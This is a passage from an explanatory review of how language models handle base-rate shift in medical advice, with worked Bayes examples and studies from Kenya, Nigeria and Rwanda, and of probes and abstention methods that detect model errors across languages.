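Software could detect the unusual wording of a message in dialect. But the text may contain no clue to label shift, where the signs of a disease stay the same but its base rate (how common it is) changes.

### The same finding in two places

Suppose a clinical finding has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. This means that 90% of patients with the disease have the finding, and 90% of patients without the disease don't. For a patient with the finding, Bayes' rule gives

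P(disease | finding) = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The table applies the rule to 1,000 patients in each of two places.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 10 | 300 |
| Patients with the disease and the finding | 9 | 270 |
| Patients with the finding but not the disease | 99 | 70 |
| Probability of disease given the finding | 9/108 = 8% | 270/340 = 79% |

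A model trained on patients from the first place would answer "no disease" for a patient with the finding, with 92% confidence. That confidence is well calibrated there, but in the second place the same answer, given with the same confidence, is right only 21% of the time. What the model learned about the finding still holds, because the finding is an equally strong sign of the disease in both places, but the base rate it learned is wrong for the second.

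At the second location, the model would answer "no disease" for every patient and be right for 70% of them. Its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.27, but its AUROC would be 0.90 at both locations because it would still be less confident about patients with the finding, who include most of its errors. A wrong base rate can therefore severely worsen calibration without affecting discrimination, whereas both were worse in the African languages that Grimbly tested.

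### Correcting the odds

The correction is simplest in odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. The finding multiplies the odds by 9, which is the sensitivity (0.9) divided by the share of patients without the disease who have the finding (0.1). This factor is the same in both places, so only the prior odds, the odds before the finding, need to change:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

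The prior odds are 1/99 in the first location and 30/70 in the second, which is 42.4 times higher. The model's 8% corresponds to odds of 9/99, or 0.091. Multiplying by 42.4 gives odds of 3.86, or a probability of 79%.

This correction can change an answer, while recalibration of the kind Grimbly tried adjusts only the confidence in it. At the second location, the correction changes "no disease" to "disease" for the 340 patients with the finding, which raises accuracy from 70% to 90%. When there are several possible diseases, it multiplies the probability of each by its new base rate divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

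To apply the correction, a model needs the disease's base rate in both its training data and the new setting. The rate in the new setting has to describe the patients who ask for help, not the whole population, and it can vary by district and month. The rate in the training data may not exist as a number, because a language model learns from textbooks, articles and web pages, and how often these mention a disease need not match how often patients have it. The correction also assumes that patients with the disease have the same signs in both places.

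### One patient or many

Suppose a model learned from equal numbers of patients in the two places, but the records didn't show which place each patient came from. Of the 448 patients with the finding, 279 had the disease, so the model would learn to estimate a 62% probability of disease for patients with the finding. That estimate is calibrated on the combined records but wrong in both places, where the true figures are 8% and 79%.

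A single message with no clue to the place can't reveal the base rate, but a large number of messages can. If a share f of patients have the finding, then

base rate = (f − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity − (1 − specificity))

At the second location, 34% of patients have the finding, so the estimated share with the disease is (0.34 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 30%. With 200 patients, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. Software that monitors a health service's incoming messages could therefore detect a new disease pattern that the model cannot detect from any single message. The estimate fails if the signs of the disease also differ, or if people with the finding are more likely to write in.

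### Questions on African and tropical diseases

*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) collected 15,275 medical questions in English from more than 60 medical schools in 16 countries and tested 30 models. GPT-4o did best on the multiple-choice questions, with 79% right, but this was 8.9 points below its score on questions from the US medical licensing exam. The gap was 5.6 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.5 for Gemma-2B, the smallest model. Newer models have since replaced all three.

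Local disease patterns are only one possible cause of the gap. Olatunji and colleagues also mention differences in treatments and equipment, and note that cancer patients in Africa typically seek professional care much later than those in Western countries. Patients who seek care later have different signs at their first visit, so correcting the base rate would not be enough. The African questions may also be harder.

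Models did better on questions that mentioned an African place than on those that did not, which Olatunji and colleagues call counter-intuitive. Medical trainees wrote most of the questions that mentioned a place, so those questions may have been easier for other reasons.

Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases*, varied the information about each patient more systematically. They started with 52 patient descriptions from the TRINDs dataset and asked Google's Gemini Ultra to name the disease. It got 61.5% right with the full descriptions, which included symptoms, location, risk factors, age and gender. It got 46.8% right with symptoms alone. Location and risk factors helped most, and leaving out age and gender slightly improved the result.

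The researchers then replaced each location with San Francisco, where the diseases are less likely. Accuracy fell, and it fell least when the description also included risk factors and complete symptoms. The drop shows that the model used the location, but not that it was wrong to. If a disease is very rare in San Francisco, another diagnosis may be the better guess for a patient there with the same symptoms. The researchers still counted only the original disease as correct, so the test can't show whether the model gave the location too much weight or too little.

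### Changing only the country

In *Does Country Matter?*, Munira and Kabir (2026) tested the effect of changing only the country named in a prompt. They used records from a community study of chronic kidney disease in Bangladesh. Each prompt listed nine facts about a person, such as age group and history of diabetes, and the model had to answer 1 for kidney disease or 0 for none. They selected 156 people whom two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, had both classified correctly with Bangladesh as the country. They then changed the country to each of 25 others and left everything else the same.

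Qwen3 still identified all 65 people with kidney disease when the country was China, Pakistan, Spain, Indonesia or India. It missed 14 when the country was Afghanistan and 15 when it was Norway or Iceland. Mistral's results hardly changed, except that it wrongly classified 20 of the 91 healthy people as having the disease when the country was the United Arab Emirates.

Some change would be reasonable, since the same facts imply a lower probability of disease where the disease is rarer. But the changes did not follow actual base rates. Qwen3 missed more cases when the country was Tonga, Mauritius or the Maldives than when it was Italy or France, even though kidney disease is more common in the first three.

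The test also exaggerates the harm. Both models had classified all 156 people correctly at the start, so any changed answer counted as an error. The sample included no one whose wrong answer would have been corrected by a new country name.

The 0-or-1 answers also don't show how much the country affected each person's probability. If only the base rate differs between two countries, changing the country should multiply everyone's odds by the same factor, the ratio of the two prior odds. Researchers could check this using the probabilities that the models assign to 1 and 0, which would help distinguish a model that applies a country's base rate from one that responds to the country's name in some other way.

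### Malaria in the dry season

A field study in Kano, Nigeria, provides a real example of a low base rate. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) covers 660 visits to two private clinics in early 2025. Community health workers drafted a plan for each patient, then revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient. The study took place in the dry season, and only 2.6% of patients tested positive for malaria. At that base rate, the finding in the example above would imply a 19% chance of disease.

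The health workers planned a malaria test for 54% of patients before the model's comments and 50% afterwards, while the physicians planned one for 24%. The comments therefore reduced testing, as a low base rate suggests they should, but only slightly. With fewer tests, the physicians' plans would also have missed more malaria, in 1.0% of patients compared with 0.5% under the health workers' revised plans, though these percentages represent only a few people.

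It is unclear whether the model's comments reflected the season. Abaluck and colleagues had designed the prompt to discourage excessive laboratory testing, which could explain the fall in malaria tests, but the comments led to more tests for anaemia and urinary tract infections. Of 27 added anaemia tests, one was positive (3.7%), compared with 11% when the researchers offered the test to all adults with relevant symptoms. Repeating the study in the rainy season would show whether the model recommends more malaria tests then.

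The study also shows why a confidence signal would matter. The model made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient. About 53% of these would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, which is only slightly better than picking at random. A reliable confidence value for each recommendation might have helped them choose, but the study did not record one.

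Academic doctors who only read the notes of 59 selected patients found errors in the revised plans 16 percentage points less often than in the original ones, but the physicians who had examined the same patients saw no significant improvement. This difference is a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on ratings of written answers or notes.

### Local information in the prompt: Penda Health

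Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, gave local information to its tool AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. The prompt describes Kenyan disease patterns, Penda's clinics and procedures, and Kenyan treatment guidelines, and includes examples of good responses. The tool shows green for no concern, yellow for advice and red for a serious problem that the clinician must acknowledge.

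*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda had randomly assigned clinicians within each clinic to the two groups. Physicians, some of them Kenyan, reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Later, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it said they were not feeling better, but the difference was not significant. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

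The study did not test the tool without the Kenyan information, so it can't show how much that information contributed. It also did not test whether the model could detect when the information was missing or out of date. Some clinicians still asked for closer agreement with Kenyan guidelines and for suggestions limited to locally available drugs.

The colours give a rough warning. The table shows the percentage of visits in which reviewers found an error, grouped by the tool's final colour for that part of the visit.

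| Final colour | Diagnosis | Treatment | Choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2 | 68.1 | 29.4 |
| Yellow | 35.3 | 54.0 | 32.5 |
| Green | 20.5 | 33.6 | 30.7 |

The colours helped to identify errors in diagnosis and treatment, although a third of the treatment plans marked green had errors. They gave no useful warning of errors in the choice of tests, which depends partly on how common each disease is.

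However, the colour rates the clinician's work, not the model's confidence in its own advice. Red can mean either that harm is likely or that it would be severe, and Penda also adjusted the colours to avoid too many alerts. If the model had the wrong base rate for malaria, it could show green for a poor plan without signalling any uncertainty.

In a later trial designed to measure patient outcomes, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

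The trial provides very little evidence about malaria because only 59 of the 9,347 patients received an antimalarial drug. Of those who did, 6 of 30 in the group with the tool and 7 of 29 in the other group had no positive test. Agweyu and colleagues warn that models trained mostly on data from rich countries may be poorly calibrated to disease patterns elsewhere, but they did not measure calibration.

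Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians ignored 23% of the alerts and followed 57% only in part. The reviewers considered the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice justified in only 28% of cases. Another study of the tool, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), reports that clinicians adopted harmful and helpful suggestions at different rates, and calls for local safeguards.

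### Ratings by local experts

For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda, about a fifth of them on malaria. Experts rated answers to about 500 of the questions on 11 criteria, including understanding of the local context. All five models scored higher than Rwandan doctors and nurses on every criterion. The best, Google's Gemini 2 Flash, averaged 4.49 out of 5. Four of the models did only slightly worse in Kinyarwanda than in English.

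The ratings suggest that these models knew a good deal about care in Rwanda, although the experts seemed to prefer the models' longer and more structured answers. But the questions don't test whether a model notices missing information, because Rutunda and colleagues told the health workers to include all essential details, and nurses then removed questions that lacked enough information for a sound answer. A model should respond to the removed questions by expressing doubt or asking for more information.

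Further training on local material can also improve ratings. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026) tests a Llama model fine-tuned for use in Nigeria on more than 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health. On 100 test questions, its overall rating was 4.9% higher than the original model's, and its rating for clinical trustworthiness was 7% higher. The trustworthiness rating measures the quality of the answers, not whether the model could identify which ones were wrong.

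### A location that is missing or unfamiliar

None of these studies measured whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy, or whether it hedged or declined to answer when it lacked local information. The table shows what they did measure and the closest available sign that a model was uncertain.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Closest sign of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Olatunji and colleagues | Accuracy and human ratings | None |
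| Asiedu and colleagues | Accuracy over five runs | Agreement between the runs |
| Munira and Kabir | Yes-or-no answers | Probability of each answer |
| Abaluck and colleagues | Tests, treatment and doctors' ratings | None |
| Korom and colleagues | Clinical errors and patient reports | Alert colour |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Treatment failure, prescribing and ratings | Alert colour |
| Rutunda and colleagues | Expert ratings | None |
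| Ajibade and colleagues | Ratings of answer quality | None |

A model that uses a stated location well may still fail to notice when the location is missing. For example, it could know that malaria is common in northern Nigeria and apply this correctly whenever a prompt mentions Kano. But if the prompt gives the same symptoms and no location, the model might assume the patient is in the United States without saying so. A test whose questions all state the location would not detect this.

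An unfamiliar location is harder still, because the model has a place name but may know nothing about the diseases there. A country's name can also be too general. Malaria, for example, is much more common around Lake Victoria than in Nairobi, so a Kenyan average would be misleading in both places.

Asiedu and colleagues already have much of the data needed for a first test. They ran each prompt five times, so their results could be used to measure self-consistency, or how often the answers to the same prompt agree. Gemini's accuracy was 15 points lower with symptoms alone than with the full description. If the model detected the missing information, its answers would also agree less often. If they agreed just as often, self-consistency would not warn users of the lower accuracy.

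A fuller test would put the same question to the model with the real location, with no location and with the name of an obscure district, then record the model's confidence and whether it asked where the patient was. It should also include questions for which location hardly matters, such as how to treat a minor burn. If the model adds the same caveat about location to those questions, the caveat is not evidence that it has detected a difference in local disease patterns.

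OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), which grades answers in health conversations against criteria written by physicians, has separate categories for global health and for responding under uncertainty. High scores in both would not show that a model expresses doubt when it lacks a local disease rate. Testing for this requires pairs of conversations that differ only in whether they include that rate.

### What an honest answer would say

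A single confidence figure is often not enough here. The model in the earlier example was well calibrated overall, but its 62% figure would have misled a clinician in either place. A more useful answer would give a probability of about 8% if the disease is as rare as in the first place, and about 79% if it is as common as in the second.

A patient needs a simpler answer. If someone with a fever has not said where they are, a model could reply: "This could be malaria. How likely that is depends on how common malaria is in your area at this time of year, which I don't know. Please get a malaria test today." This reply tells the patient which fact is missing and gives advice that is safe without it, unlike a general suggestion to see a doctor.

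The model needs to prompt the user for the location only if the answer could change the advice. Suppose a clinic tests anyone with at least a 5% chance of disease. A patient with the finding needs a test in both places, because 8% and 79% are both above 5%. But the location would matter if the clinic had no tests and had to decide whether to treat.

Asking the patient has limits too. Patients can name their district and the month, but are unlikely to know what share of people with fever there have malaria. A model's training data may include a typical rate, but not an outbreak that began afterwards. The model would need current figures from a local clinic or health authority, and without them its answer should include a warning that the estimate is based on older data.

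## Does the model hold an internal sign of doubt that works across languages?

The confidence measures described so far use only a model's output. The model's internal calculations contain far more information, some of which may indicate that an answer is likely to be wrong. If this sign takes the same form in every language, a developer could learn to detect it in English, where labelled questions are plentiful, and then use it in Khmer or Amharic.

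### Reading confidence from activations

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer, several thousand numbers represent a token and its context. This list of numbers is the hidden state, h. The simplest probe turns it into a confidence value:

p = σ(v · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight in the list v, then adds the results and a constant b. The function σ converts the total into a probability. To find v and b, researchers ask the model many questions, save the hidden states, label each answer right or wrong, and fit the probe to predict the labels, without changing the language model itself.

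The middle layers are the natural place to look for a sign of doubt shared across languages. Early layers mostly process the words of the input language, and the last layers prepare words in the output language. In the middle layers, a French question and its Spanish translation produce similar hidden states. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether this shared space is centred on English or neutral between languages.

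### Questions with a false premise

In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes trained to recognise false premises in one language also work in others. They trained a separate probe for each layer and language, using pairs of questions such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" and "When did Google release ChatGPT?", the second of which has a false premise. GPT-4o translated the questions from English into seven Asian languages, including Khmer and Lao, and linguists checked the translations.

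In Qwen2.5-7B, probes transferred between languages worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19. Even at layer 19, a probe trained in English was correct on 89% of the English questions but only 79% of the Khmer ones. Probes trained in Khmer lost less accuracy when tested on other languages.

The difference between languages turned out to be roughly linear, so a simple correction to the hidden states removed much of it without any further training. One correction, mean shifting, moves every hidden state in the target language by the same amount:

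h′ = h + (μ_source − μ_target)

Here μ is the average hidden state in each language. The other correction, linear projection, multiplies each hidden state by a matrix W, which Xiao and colleagues chose to bring the hidden states of translated questions as close as possible to those of the originals. Neither correction requires knowing which target-language questions have a false premise, but projection does require a set of translated questions.

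Mean shifting closed much of the gap, and projection closed nearly all of it. In Qwen2.5-14B, projection raised accuracy to 88.2% in Khmer with a probe trained on Malay, and to 86.6% in Lao with a probe trained on Thai. These figures are the best of many combinations of layer and probe language, so they are probably a little high.

Mean shifting adds the same amount to the probe's total for every question in a language, so, like recalibration, it can't change how those questions rank. It helped because Xiao and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed cut-off, and the shift moved the totals back to the right side of it. Projection can also change the ranking.

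The labels in this test record whether a question has a false premise, not whether the model answers it correctly. False premises are a common cause of wrong answers, but a model can also get a sound question wrong. A health service would need a probe that predicts whether the model's answer is right.

### A probe trained in French

Kyriakou and colleagues trained such a probe on answers in French and tested it in English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. They used short written answers to general-knowledge questions, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was right. Their probe reads a weighted average of all L layers:

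h̄ = Σ αₗ hₗ, with αₗ = exp(wₗ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ)

p = σ(v · h̄ + b)

Training sets the layer weights w along with v and b. Removing middle layers from the average made the probe worse in all languages, while removing some of the last layers improved its results in new languages, perhaps because the probe had learned details specific to French from those layers.

The table shows results on MKQA, one of the two question sets. The probe read the hidden state at the last token of the answer.

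| Language | Qwen3: AUROC of French probe | Qwen3: AUROC of probe trained in that language | Qwen3: AUROC of token probability | Llama-3.1: AUROC of French probe | Llama-3.1: accuracy | Llama-3.1: ECE of French probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 27% | 0.11 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 24% | 0.54 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 38% | 0.16 |
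| Polish | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 26% | 0.15 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 17% | 0.11 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 14% | 0.49 |

The French probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in every language. Across all pairs of training and test languages, probes tended to separate them better when the two languages were related, and worst when a probe trained on another language was tested in Japanese. The researchers suggest this is because hidden states differ more between distant languages. The weights v pick out the direction in which right and wrong French answers differ, and that direction may be slightly different in Japanese. The pattern is loose, though, since the French probe did better in Russian than in English with Qwen3, and as well in Japanese as in Spanish with Llama-3.1.

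Calibration instead tended to follow the model's accuracy. The constant b partly reflects how often the model is right in French. If the model is about as accurate in another language, the probe's confidence will be about right there. Otherwise, it will be too high or too low. This is the same label shift as in the malaria example, with right answers in place of patients who have the disease.

Accuracy can't explain all the results in the table. Llama-3.1 was almost as accurate in Spanish as in French, but the French probe's ECE rose from 0.11 in French to 0.54 in Spanish. In Russian, where accuracy was 10 points lower than in French, ECE stayed at 0.11. A constant difference between the two languages' hidden states, which mean shifting would remove, could produce the Spanish result. It would raise the probe's confidence on every answer and leave AUROC unchanged. Kyriakou and colleagues did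 not try mean shifting, so this remains a guess.

The probe was not clearly better at ranking answers than ordinary token probability, which needs no training and no access to hidden states. In Qwen3, token probability had the higher AUROC in English, Polish and Japanese, and the two were about equal in the other languages. The probe was better calibrated. In Spanish, for example, its ECE was 0.20, compared with 0.61 for token probability. Recalibrating the token probabilities might have closed that gap.

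The probe also worked, though less well, on the last token of the question, so some information about a coming error is present before the model starts to answer. On the same set with Qwen3, the AUROC from this token was 0.67 to 0.73 in the five European languages and 0.57 in Japanese.

### Better calibration before the last layer

Zhou and colleagues looked for the signal without training a probe. A model normally turns only its last hidden state into word probabilities, using a matrix W. They applied the same matrix to the hidden state at every layer ℓ and recorded the probability that each layer gave to the model's final answer ŷ:

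confidenceₗ = softmax(W hₗ) at ŷ

LLaMA3's calibration improved steadily up to the last layer in English, but in most other languages it was best some layers earlier and then got worse. Taking confidence from layer 29 instead of layer 32 reduced expected calibration error by more than 13 percentage points in German and more than 16 in Hindi.

Their method, LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble), chooses layers separately for each language. It uses labelled questions to find the layers with a lower ECE than the last layer, then averages the probabilities from those layers for new questions. The answer stays the same, and the extra computation is negligible. The table shows averages over languages on held-out MMMLU questions, with ECE in percent.

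| Source of confidence | LLaMA3 ECE | LLaMA3 AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4 | 0.64 | 24.4 | 0.68 |
| Best single layer for all languages | 14.3 | 0.71 | 17.6 | 0.67 |
| Average of good layers, same for all languages | 11.8 | 0.74 | 13.1 | 0.69 |
| LACE | 6.0 | 0.73 | 11.4 | 0.68 |
| LACE with temperature scaling | 4.3 | 0.73 | 4.9 | 0.68 |

For LLaMA3, the earlier layers also ranked answers better, which recalibrating the last layer could not have done. AUROC rose even more for a 70-billion-parameter version, from 0.65 to 0.79. For Aya, AUROC hardly changed, so only calibration improved.

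It is unclear how much of the gain comes from an internal sign of doubt. Earlier layers of LLaMA3 may just give less probability to tokens other than the option letters. In the main comparison, LACE also had a separate temperature for each language, while the last layer had one for all languages, and this difference could explain part of the final improvement in ECE.

Results on written answers were more modest. On open trivia questions, LACE reduced LLaMA3's average ECE outside English from 25.7% to 21.1% but raised it in English from 15.5% to 18.2%. On mathematics problems, it halved ECE outside English, from 38.4% to 19.3%. Bengali improved most, from 66% at the last layer to 1.6% at layer 23. But the model solved only 18% of those problems, so uniformly low confidence could explain that result.

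LACE needs labelled questions in each language, and the main tests used 1,000. With 500, it chose nearly the same layers, but with 100 its choice became unstable. LACE therefore doesn't remove the need for local test data, which is the main obstacle in a low-resource language.

### When the signal does not transfer

The most direct evidence against a universal sign of doubt comes from a comparison of English and Arabic. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) gave six models 772 questions in English and in Arabic translation. They trained detectors to recognise false answers from attention patterns, token probabilities and changes between layers.

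| Model | AUROC in Arabic, trained in Arabic | AUROC in Arabic, trained in English |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Aya | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Ministral | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| ALLaM | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| SILMA | 0.79 | 0.43 |

SILMA, a model optimised for Arabic, clearly had a usable signal in Arabic, but a detector trained in English did worse than chance at finding it. Transfer also failed for ALLaM, a model built for Arabic and English. Alansari and colleagues suggest that concentrating on Arabic leaves the two languages less well aligned inside the model. If so, adapting a model to a local language could improve its answers but stop an English-trained detector from working. This evidence comes from about 190 test questions and two Arabic-focused models, which is enough to justify caution but not to establish a general rule.

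A study of mixed Hindi and English seems more encouraging, but its results are hard to interpret. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) replaced some words in Hindi reading-comprehension questions with English ones. Probes trained on English reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.94 on the mixed text, and probes trained on Hindi reached 0.94 to 0.99.

The English-trained probes did better on the mixed text than on English, where the best reached 0.84. This suggests that the wrong answers in the mixed text were unusually easy to spot. One model, Mistral, got under 1% of the Hindi and mixed questions right, compared with 61% in English. Singh marked answers by how many words they shared with a reference answer, so a correct answer written in English could count as wrong. The probes may partly have detected which language the model answered in.

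There is little evidence about languages with much less text. Xiao and colleagues' results in Khmer and Lao are encouraging but concern false premises. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) tests a hidden-state detector in French, Bangla and Amharic. With Mistral-7B, the detector scored 98.4% in English and 96.2% in French on one test. It did worse in Bangla and worst in Amharic, though still better than chance and standard confidence measures. The study attributes the Amharic result to the model's poor recall of facts in that language, which gives a detector less information to use. Kyriakou and colleagues tested only well-resourced languages and expect their probe to do worse in others.

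### Facts that most models don't know

Sometimes a model lacks the knowledge in whatever language it is asked. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, looked for such gaps using 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, mostly about Arab culture. They asked five open models of 8 to 120 billion parameters for each fact, eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. A fact counted as known if at least 75% of the answers were right and as unknown if fewer than 25% were.

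Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. Even among the tenth of facts with the most popular subjects, every model had an unknown rate of at least 58%. Asking in English helped only modestly, so translating the question would fix only a small part of the problem. For the largest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, 75% of the facts were unknown in Arabic and 67% in English. These figures are slightly too high because the automatic marking sometimes rejected correct answers.

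The models mostly lacked the same facts. The researchers measured this with the Jaccard overlap:

overlap = (facts unknown to both models) / (facts unknown to at least one)

For models from different families, the overlap was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16 to 0.61 for known ones. Much of this contrast would arise by chance when models lack most of the facts. If two models each lacked 85% of the facts, chosen independently, the overlap would already be 0.74 for unknown facts and 0.08 for known ones. Relative to chance, known facts overlapped more strongly, at 5 to 12 times the expected value in Arabic, against 1.1 to 1.6 times for unknown facts.

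A developer could still use the list of facts unknown to one model as a first warning list for another. Between 76% and 99% of the facts on such a list were unknown to the second model too, which was 4 to 22 percentage points better than assuming that it knew nothing.

Aijaz and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden state just before the answer, using equal numbers of Arabic and English questions. The probes separated known facts from facts that a model never got right with an AUROC of 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B. The best layers were again around the middle or somewhat later. These high values come from an easy comparison, because the researchers left out facts that a model got right only some of the time. Since they trained the probes on both languages, the result shows that one probe can work in both, but it doesn't show whether a probe trained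 only on English would work in Arabic.

### Does the model know that it doesn't know?

A probe can predict a model's errors without detecting any internal sign of doubt. A person who has never seen the model could guess from the subject alone that it will do badly on the history of a small Omani town. A probe could also rely on the subject, because the hidden state represents what a question is about and the probe could learn which subjects tend to go with wrong answers.

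Aijaz and colleagues ruled out two simple versions of this explanation. Subject popularity predicted unknown facts with an AUROC of at most 0.60, and question length with at most 0.58. A probe also did no better than chance at layer 0, before any processing. That check is weaker than it sounds, because the probe reads the last token of the prompt, which is the same formatting marker for every question and contains no information about the question at layer 0.

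The overlap between models makes it harder to rule out that the probes detect only how obscure a subject is. If models mostly lack the same facts, a probe on Llama's hidden states might predict Gemma's errors nearly as well as Llama's. A better test would use only facts that exactly one of the two models knows. If each model's probe still identified the facts that model lacks, it would have to be detecting more than obscurity. None of these studies reports such a test.

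Even a signal specific to the model may not affect how it answers. Kyriakou and colleagues removed layers only from the probe's input, so their results show what the probe relies on. To find out whether the model uses the signal, researchers would have to change it inside the model and see whether the replies become more or less cautious.

The models' answers suggest that they make little use of this internal signal. Gemma-4-12B's hidden states distinguished known from unknown facts well, but the model expressed doubt in at least one of its eight answers for only 5.5% of the unknown facts in Arabic and 0.1% in English. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 51.5% in Arabic and 5.0% in English. All five models hedged more in Arabic, so they are more likely to warn a user about the same unknown fact in Arabic than in English.

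Xiao and colleagues tried to close this gap by adding a hint that the question's premise might be false. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 31% to 42% in English and from 20% to 44% in Vietnamese, but only from 8% to 12% in Khmer and from 1% to 2% in Lao. The 72-billion-parameter version improved more in those last two languages, reaching 45% in Khmer and 38% in Lao. The comparison covers only questions with a false premise, so it can't show how often the hint would make a model reject a sound question.

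A deployer may not need to know whether the signal amounts to knowledge, as long as it predicts errors. But a probe needs the model's hidden states, which a service can't see if it uses a commercial model through an ordinary interface. It also needs people or another model to label answers as right or wrong. Kyriakou and colleagues had native speakers check a sample of GPT-4.1's judgements. The speakers agreed with about 90% of them, but agreement was lowest in Japanese, where GPT-4.1 mostly erred by marking right answers wrong. Such errors may well be more common in a language that the judging model reads poorly, and a probe tested against its labels could then appear better or worse than it is.

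## What can be done at answer time, without retraining?

Users who can't see a model's hidden states can still ask it to check its own answer, put the question to it in several languages, or tell it to reason in English. Most of these methods need extra requests to the model for every question.

Having a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold requires no extra model calls, but it helps less where confidence is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), keeping only the 20% of answers with the highest confidence cut Qwen's error rate from 44% to 10% on English medical questions, but only from 57% to 35% on a different set of medical questions in Arabic.

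### Reviewing an answer in related languages

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, carried out the first study of abstention across languages. Their method takes five calls:

1. The model answers the question.
2. In three separate calls, it writes a paragraph of feedback on that answer, each time in a different language related to the language of the question.
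3. It reads the answer and the feedback, and judges whether the answer is true. If it judges the answer false, the system abstains.

They tested the method on machine-translated exam questions in eight high-resource languages and seven low-resource languages of South Asia. Their measure was

abstention accuracy = (right answers given + wrong answers withheld) / (all questions)

| Abstention accuracy (%) | Aya-13B, high-resource | Aya-13B, low-resource | GPT-4, high-resource | GPT-4, low-resource |
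|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 61.3 | 48.6 | 43.2 | 48.7 |
| Feedback in the question's language | 51.2 | 55.1 | 72.8 | 61.3 |
| Feedback in English | 61.1 | 59.9 | 78.9 | 61.7 |
| Feedback in three related languages | 63.1 | 63.5 | 78.5 | 67.8 |

Aya's stated confidence took meaningful values between 0 and 1 in high-resource languages. In low-resource languages, however, it gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question, which makes a confidence threshold useless.

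Feedback in related languages conflicted more often than feedback in a single language, and abstention decisions were most accurate on questions where the feedback conflicted. Cultural similarity seemed to matter more than grammatical similarity. In one comparison, choosing languages from the same cultural group raised the average for low-resource languages from 44% to 53%.

A developer can't decide in English which questions a model should abstain on and then apply that decision to other languages. The questions on which a model abstained overlapped by 74.5% among three related languages, but only by 48.1% among three unrelated ones.

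Abstention accuracy can make a useless system look good, because a system that never answers gets credit for every question it would have got wrong. The models in Grimbly's study got 35% of the questions right in African languages, so they would score 65% by never answering. That is higher than Aya's 63.5% in the table, although the models and questions differ.

### Deciding whether the feedback should count

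Wrong feedback can lead a model to withhold a right answer. *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) adds a test meant to filter out unhelpful feedback. After answering, the model judges its answer three times without feedback. It then writes three pieces of feedback in each feedback language and judges the answer again after each one. With three languages, the whole process takes 22 calls per question.

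The test compares two quantities:

direct effect = JSD(judgements without feedback, coin toss)

feedback effect = JSD(judgements with feedback, judgements without feedback)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. If the feedback effect is larger in at least one language, the system takes a majority vote over all nine judgements made with feedback. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote over the three made without feedback.

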